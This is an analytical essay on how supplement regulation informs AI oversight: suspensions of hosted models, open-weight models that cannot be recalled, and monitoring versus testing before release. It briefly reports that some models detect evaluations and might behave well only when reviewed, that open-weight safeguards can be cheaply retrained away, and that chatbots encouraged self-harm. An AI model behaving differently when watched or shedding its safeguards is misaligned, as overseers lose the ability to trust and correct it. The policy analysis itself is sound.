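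Two days after Anthropic turned off its models, more than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift its ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find flaws in their own systems before criminals did. They had a commercial interest in getting it back, but the complaint was fair. Withdrawing a model that finds security flaws can make other people less safe, which rarely happens when a diet pill is withdrawn.

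A provider can reduce this disruption by keeping an older, well-tested model available. When Willison's requests failed, he got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Many customers could probably manage with a slightly worse model for a few weeks, though perhaps not those who needed Mythos for security work.

Individual users can be just as reluctant to give up a model. Some people treated GPT-4o as a confidant or romantic partner, and when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 they organised a campaign to keep it, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, but that could have been hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI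 was retiring an old product, not responding to an emergency, so it could give in. But if a model harmed people partly by making them depend on it, those people might campaign hardest against withdrawing it.

Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. A company preparing to go public has a strong financial reason to keep selling its best product unless someone forces it to stop.

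American law is unclear about when the government can order a company to withdraw an AI model after release. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government used export controls, which are designed to keep technology away from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in how the United States uses export controls. They would be poorly suited to a model whose main danger was that Americans would use it to harm other Americans. Several bills in Congress would give officials power to block or suspend dangerous models, but none has passed.

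A better starting point would be the FDA's power to order a food recall if a firm won't act voluntarily. A similar rule for hosted models would need a deadline of hours rather than days and a way to protect secret evidence. Under such a rule, a company would also know what it had to fix.

### Copies that nobody can call back

In 2026 companies in several countries released capable models that anyone can download. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Zhipu, also offer open-weight models, which many American firms use.

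If Amazon found a serious danger in Ergo, it could remove the file from its website and publish a safer version, but it couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers or make anyone install the replacement. It could also change the licence. Law-abiding companies might then stop using the model, but a criminal would ignore the new licence, much as sellers of spiked supplements ignore the FDA.

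People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report on Chinese models written with the House's select committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. A company that hosts a model can also run filters on requests and answers, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave these out.

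The report's example is a Zhipu model. In September an American developer found that the model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' Republican chairs wanted to alarm people about China, but the government's standards agency also rated the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

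Developers may not know whom to warn. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba might have no record that Airbnb uses its models.

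### How long would removal take?

The chairs compared Chinese models with Huawei's telephone network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The chairs warned that removing Chinese models once they were established would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

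A single company may not need years, since the chairs themselves wrote that replacing models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work". Replacing software also requires no physical work on towers. Finding the models is harder. A company can download one, retrain it, rename it and build it into a product, and the next company may buy that product without knowing that it contains the model. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could therefore take years even if each replacement took months.

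An inventory of the models in use would help, and one group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". GAO wanted a list of supplements for much the same reason. But a list of the models that honest businesses use wouldn't include criminals' copies.

### The case for open weights

Some advantages of open weights come from the same lack of control. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and the model won't change between tests. The provider of a hosted model can change it without telling anyone. Fable 5 had a hidden limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic dropped a day after release. A researcher who didn't know about the limit could have concluded that the model was bad at the work.

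Downloaded models also compete with expensive hosted ones. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that the free Chinese models were good enough for many uses and undercut American services. He presented this as a problem for the United States, but a small firm or a hospital with little money clearly benefits from a cheap model that works. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the same commission, also says that China's open approach has helped its laboratories improve their models faster.

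A customer with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on one provider. Businesses using Fable 5 lost access in one evening because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government, but nobody could have cut off a business running Ergo on its own computers. The House chairs worry that cheap Chinese models will create dependence on Beijing. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which could deprive American firms of future versions, but they would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

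A bill in Congress would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This might reduce the risk of hidden Chinese influence, but an American model with its safeguards removed would be just as hard to recall as a Chinese one.

### Added risk

Supporters of open weights often argue that a new model should be judged by its added risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with it than with tools they already have. They say that if an equally capable model is already free to download, blocking the new one protects nobody and denies people its benefits. Anthropic made a similar argument for a hosted model when it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5.

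This seems to me the right kind of comparison, but it can go wrong in two ways.

One problem is that each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose every new model makes a certain attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the last. Each adds little, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). CNAS (2026), a security think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities, not just by how far they trail American ones. A regulator could do both by comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

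The other mistake is to compare only what the models can do. By that measure, the Zhipu model added nothing when it came out, because it was no better than Mythos Preview at building attacks. But anyone could download the Zhipu model and run it unmonitored. Only selected organisations could use Mythos, about 200 firms by June according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic could cut them off. An open-weight model should therefore be compared with other open-weight models, since a hosted model whose provider logs users and can turn it off isn't an equivalent tool for a criminal.

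By that comparison, Ergo may add little danger. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI. But coding tests are only a rough guide to danger, because a model can be mediocre at programming and still be unusually helpful with biology.

### When monitoring finds a dangerous open-weight model

Monitoring an open-weight model after release can still do some good. Researchers can publish a warning, and software companies can fix the flaws that the model is good at finding. Websites can stop offering the model, which would at least slow its spread.

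The biggest models are also hard to run in secret. At one byte per parameter, Mistral's Large 4 would need about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users would rent computers from a cloud company, and a government could order that company to stop running the model. But smaller versions need less memory, and a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government can buy its own machines.

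In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. The House chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, DeepSeek couldn't have seen or stopped the attack, and the banks could only repair their own systems.

A provider that discovers a danger in a hosted model in time can end everyone's access to the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can only offer warnings and repairs while the copies keep running. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than the same testing for a hosted one, because it is the developer's last chance to keep the model from everyone who might misuse it.

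## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

The table below compares supplements with hosted models and open-weight models separately, because the two kinds of model differ greatly once something goes wrong.

| | Ephedra | OxyElite Pro | Hidden drugs | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the harm | Customers and their doctors | Liver specialists at one hospital | Often nobody, though an FDA test can find the drug | The provider, if it searches its logs, or the victim | The victim, if anyone |
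| Who holds the records | Mainly the largest seller | Hospitals | Nobody | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| Can anyone count use? | Roughly, from industry estimates | Partly, from shop sales | No | Yes, but usually only the provider | No |
| What the government must prove | An unreasonable risk | A missing notification, or probable serious harm to order a recall | That the product contains the drug | No settled US rule | No settled US rule |
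| Time to withdraw | Ten years from the first reports | 64 days from the Honolulu report | 110 days from warning to recall for biQ-FEL | Under five hours from the order for Fable 5 | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Worst single event | A user's death | A user's death | A user's death | Possibly thousands of deaths | Possibly thousands of deaths |

The times are measured from different starting points, so only the large differences matter much. Fable 5's five hours are counted from a government order, while most of ephedra's ten years were spent arguing over whether to issue one. The response to L-tryptophan was faster than for any supplement in the table. The FDA asked for a recall ten days after a field investigator raised the alarm.

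### Evidence in the company's hands

Metabolife had more than ten times as many complaints as the FDA had received about all ephedra products. The lesson that firms hold the evidence applies even more strongly to AI, because providers log what their hosted models do.

Even if AI companies have disclosed much more than Metabolife did, a company's willingness to search its records may depend on what happens when it finds a problem.

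*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend some of its resources looking for harm before launch, which lowers its chance of developing the product. The regulator can act only after launch. If it then uses fines and bans in the way otherwise best for society, the firm doesn't look for harm, because proof of harm wouldn't raise its profit. If the regulator would have allowed the product anyway, the proof only brings a fine. If it would have banned the product, the proof prevents the ban but brings a fine that takes all the profit.

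Real companies also worry about lawsuits, their reputation and their own staff, so they do look for problems. The theoretical model is still a good argument against fining a company for every problem it finds in its own logs and promptly reports.

The logs have gaps too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A log can record what a chatbot said about a drug dose, but not whether the user took it. Many people also use a model through another company's app. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government's AI testing centre, reports that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs. A reporting duty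 that covered only the developer would therefore miss some of the harm.

### Harm per user

Multivitamins dominated the FDA's list of most-reported supplements, probably because so many people take them. Counts of AI incidents can mislead in the same way, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found for chatbots and self-harm. It estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

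| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in a public incident database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the risk in any one conversation fell by nearly half. Someone who read only the database would think the problem had become six times worse. The risk per conversation helps a parent judge whether chatbots are getting safer, and the number of bad responses helps a health department estimate how many people need help.

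The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assumed that other chatbots behaved similarly. They estimated only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen.

AI has the denominator problem too, because providers of hosted models know how many people use them but don't have to publish the number. The researchers had to piece it together from web traffic and company announcements. Requiring large providers to report usage would cost them very little.

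Better usage figures wouldn't help much with deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues also looked at cyberattacks and deepfake scams and couldn't tell whether the risk was rising or falling. Attackers don't register their activity, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. For open-weight models, even the number of ordinary users is unknown.

### What the government has to prove

The burden of proof affected how fast the FDA could act. It is largely why the agency seized synthetic ephedrine more than two years before it banned the herbal version.

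An easier burden of proof lets a regulator act sooner, but the regulator still needs money, staff and the will to act. Supplements with hidden drugs are the best example. The FDA needed only a laboratory test to prove its case, yet some of those products stayed on sale for years.

Removing the government's burden of proof altogether can make its decisions hard to check. The order against Fable 5 took effect within hours, but the government's letter contained no details, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could judge whether the danger justified the order.

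Figueroa and colleagues offer a sensible way to choose between these extremes. The regulator in their model cares more about consumers than about profits, so it tends to be too cautious. When the expected harm is small, society does best by limiting the regulator's budget for investigations. When it is moderate, they recommend higher fines but no power to ban a product without proof. The regulator should have ample resources, the heaviest fines and the power to ban on suspicion only when the expected harm is very large.

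By that standard, the 1994 Act suits vitamins better than stimulants. A frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon would belong with the stimulants. But the analysis behind that standard concerns products that a firm can't easily modify, whereas a provider can patch a hosted model. A short suspension while the provider fixes the problem would often serve the same purpose as a ban.

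### Successors, boundaries and growth

After the FDA objected to DMAA, USPlabs had a new formula on sale in about eight months. AI developers can release a new version in weeks, so an order that named one model would soon be out of date. But a new version may fix the fault, and officials can rerun the same tests to check. For a hosted model, an order could cover later versions until the developer showed that the problem was gone. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain a copy and rename it.

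Supplement firms also took advantage of unclear boundaries. One put an unapproved sweetener in an iced tea mix and, after an FDA warning, called the mix a supplement. AI laws often set their boundary by the amount of computing a developer used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to build a powerful model while staying below such a limit. One is to let the model spend longer on each answer, which requires no extra training.

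This worry seems exaggerated for the largest developers, since a company like OpenAI could hardly persuade anyone that it doesn't make frontier models. It is more serious for a smaller company that retrains a downloaded model until it is as dangerous as the ones the law covers. To address that, officials could also cover any model found in testing to have specific dangerous abilities, whatever it cost to train.

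Market growth is a weaker parallel. Supplement sales rose from about $4 billion a year in 1994 to more than $46 billion by 2019. RAPS, which defends the 1994 Act, accepts that the number of factories grew far faster than the FDA's ability to inspect them. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so testing each new one should remain manageable.

Monitoring what people do with those models may be harder, because the number of apps and agents could grow as fast as the number of supplements did. Close supervision can require many people. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, who studied whether drug-style approval would suit AI. Software can search AI logs far faster than an examiner can read a bank's accounts, but people still have to decide which results matter.

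### What favours monitoring for AI

The tools for monitoring hosted models are much better than anything the FDA had in 1994. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that commercial technology already existed for 15. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates. He rated none of them adequate against a capable government that runs a model and wants to evade control.

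AI safety tests are less established than toxicology, which is another reason to rely on monitoring. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests with the stress tests that American regulators ran on housing lenders before 2008. Those tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. If testers can't imagine a harm, a longer review may not find it, but real use might.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, turns this into a formal argument. Here is a version with invented numbers. A technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it also does damage of 2 in each. Releasing it loses 0.2 on average in the first period:

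1 − (0.6 × 2) = −0.2

If use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, society can stop using it if it is and continue if it is safe. The second period is then worth 0.4 on average. After subtracting the average loss of 0.2 in the first period, the total is a gain of 0.2, even though the technology was probably harmful. If nobody can reverse the release, the second period loses another 0.2 on average, and the total is a loss of 0.4.

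In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption instead. Gans attributes the difference to their assumption that society learns about the risks over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. So part of the disagreement is about whether researchers can find the harm in a laboratory. They can probably find out that way whether a model helps people make a known poison, but probably not how a flattering chatbot affects lonely people.

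Gans also assumes that full release always reveals the damage, which is optimistic given how long ephedra was on sale. If monitoring in the example above might miss the damage, leaving a harmful product in use, then release is worthwhile only when the chance of detecting the damage in the first period is more than two in three. The case for learning from release therefore depends on effective monitoring, which supplements mostly didn't have.

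Delaying a product's release has drawbacks too. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, find that a regulator should more readily approve products that greatly benefit people other than the maker, to avoid discouraging firms from developing them. The regulator in their model can still withdraw the product later, and needs that power because a firm that doesn't pay for the harm its product causes would release it immediately and never withdraw it.

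### What counts against it

Open-weight models lack most of these advantages. In one respect, their developers are worse off than a supplement maker that has sold every bottle, because customers eventually use up the supplements, while anyone who has the model weights can keep copying them.

Deliberate misuse is also rare with supplements. Someone using an AI model to plan a cyberattack, however, intends the harm and tries to hide it, perhaps by splitting the work between several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious.

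The OxyElite Pro patients knew what they had taken, but people harmed by an AI model may never have used it. The AI Now Institute distinguishes between the organisations that use an AI system and the people they use it on. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that the employer used AI to sort applications, so they have no reason to complain about it.

Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. This problem is worse for pre-release tests than for monitoring, because logs of real use record what the model did when it had no reason to suspect a test. But a model that could tell when its actions would be reviewed might behave well only then.

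Most supplements pose little danger, so the FDA could reasonably rely on monitoring for most of them and concentrate on the risky ones. A regulator can't sort frontier models that way, because the same model writes birthday poems and looks for flaws in hospital software. Most uses of a model are harmless too, but approving or withdrawing it affects every use unless the provider can block the dangerous ones separately.

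### How much harm a delay allows

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million people use a hosted model each week and that it causes one serious harm per million users each week. That makes 100 harms a week, or about 870 if the provider takes two months to withdraw or fix the model.

| Delay | Harms |
|---|---|
| Five hours, as with Fable 5 after the order | 3 |
| One week | 100 |
| Two months | 870 |
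| 83 days, the time OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach | 1,190 |
| Ten years, as with ephedra | 52,000 |

A test before release would probably miss a harm this rare. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, testers would need about 3 million user-weeks of ordinary use, which would take 10,000 volunteers nearly six years.

Monitoring would find a rare harm much sooner in a widely used AI model than in a supplement. If the harm happened about 100 times a week and only 7 per cent of cases led to a report, the provider would get about seven reports a week and have 20 within three weeks. The FDA took seven years to gather enough reports about Hydroxycut. A large number of users helps because even a harm that is very rare per user happens often enough for someone to see a pattern.

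Review before release might also lead to more harm than it prevents. Suppose the model prevents two comparable harms per million user-weeks, perhaps by warning people about dangerous combinations of medicines. A two-month review that found and fixed the fault would avoid 870 harms, but the delay would allow 1,740 harms that the model would have prevented.

A gradual release reduces the harm before discovery only if the company monitors its first users much more closely than it could through ordinary reports. If the company first offered the model to 1 million people, one would be harmed each week, or about nine during a two-month delay. But at the same reporting rate, 20 reports would take more than five years to arrive. By then about 286 people would have been harmed, the same number as after a full release, though more slowly. With a hosted model, the company can monitor users more closely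 by reading the logs.

### When one event is too many

If there is instead a one in 1,000 chance each week that someone uses the model to kill 100,000 people, the average toll is 100 deaths a week, or about 870 over two months. This is the same average toll as in the earlier example of frequent small harms, if every harm there was a death.

We would now learn very little from monitoring. The chance of seeing no attack is more than 99 per cent over the first two months and still about 95 per cent over a full year, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

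In the earlier example, cutting the shutdown delay from two months to five hours reduced the harm from 870 cases to three. Here, a faster shutdown could prevent a second attack, but the first 100,000 people would already be dead. A test before release that caught the danger half the time, and led the developer to fix it, would halve the expected death toll.

To do as well, monitoring would have to catch people while they were still preparing to cause harm. A provider might notice someone asking for help with a pathogen and block them before they had learned enough to use it. Near misses, meaning dangerous events that happened to cause no harm, are therefore much more valuable for AI than for supplements. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

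*Certified Safe* (2024) points out that existing liability law can't handle damages large enough to bankrupt the company responsible. Such a company has no more legal reason to avoid killing 100,000 people than to avoid a smaller disaster that would also bankrupt it.

American drug law began in 1906 with powers to act after sale, and Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, after experience had shown the need for it. Carpenter and Ezell see a weakness in waiting for such experience with AI, because the worst harms could create conditions that are hard to escape.

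The illustration suggests that monitoring after release is enough on its own when all of these conditions hold:

- The harm before withdrawal would be small enough for society to bear.
- Someone can see the harm, or the attempt to cause it, and connect it with the model.
- The provider can stop or fix every copy.
- Somebody has both the authority and a strong reason to make the provider act quickly.

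| | Many small harms | One event that could kill thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Monitoring can suffice | Test for known dangers before release, then monitor for attempts |
| Open-weight model | Test for common harms before release, because they may continue after discovery | Test before release, and give the government the power to block it |

Many uses of hosted models probably fall in the top left box, so an approval process for every chatbot update would be hard to justify on this evidence. But one model can belong in two boxes at once, since it may give millions of people slightly bad advice and also help a few of them attack a power grid. It makes sense to test before release for the few catastrophic dangers that experts can specify, and to leave the many smaller harms to monitoring. If testers can't tell whether a model has one of those catastrophic abilities, the same reasoning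 supports releasing it as a hosted model first and publishing its weights only when they know more.

### What monitoring would need

A system that relied on monitoring could avoid most of the supplement failures, but it would need more than a duty to report disasters.

- **A register of models and versions.** It would name the responsible company and the main products that use each model. The FDA itself proposed a mandatory product list for supplements in February 2019, after 25 years without one.
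- **Usage figures.** Large providers would send the regulator the number of users and tasks, so that it could tell a more dangerous model from a more popular one.
- **A duty to search.** Providers would have to keep their logs for a set time, look through them regularly and let outside assessors check how they did it.
- **Warnings to victims.** A company that learned its model had broken into someone's system would have to tell the owner within days.
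- **A power to suspend.** The regulator could act on a reasonable probability of serious harm, with evidence that a court could review promptly. It would need to be able to cover later versions with the same fault.
- **A substitute model.** Providers would keep a safer model ready for customers.
- **A budget that grows with use.** A fee on the largest providers could pay for this, provided they had no say in how the regulator spent it.

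*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting costs companies money only when an adverse event occurs. Searching logs, by contrast, costs money even when nothing has gone wrong, and it means looking at private conversations. Automated searches could limit how many conversations people read, but some users will reasonably object to the searching itself.

Open-weight models would still escape most of the list, although a register could record their release and known products.

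The hardest part may be keeping up the effort after a successful launch. Even regulators with strong powers before sale struggle with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise finds that the FDA's monitoring of AI medical devices is weaker than its review before sale, because the monitoring depends heavily on manufacturers to report problems themselves.

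The AI Now Institute's explanation is that a regulator has the most influence while a company is waiting for permission to sell. A regulator that relied on monitoring after release would lack that influence, unless it could delay the company's next launch. Frontier developers release new models often, so Congress could require them to finish the monitoring they promised for one model before releasing another. This would be a modest form of review before release, but it would check the company's past conduct, which is much easier to judge than the safety of a new model.
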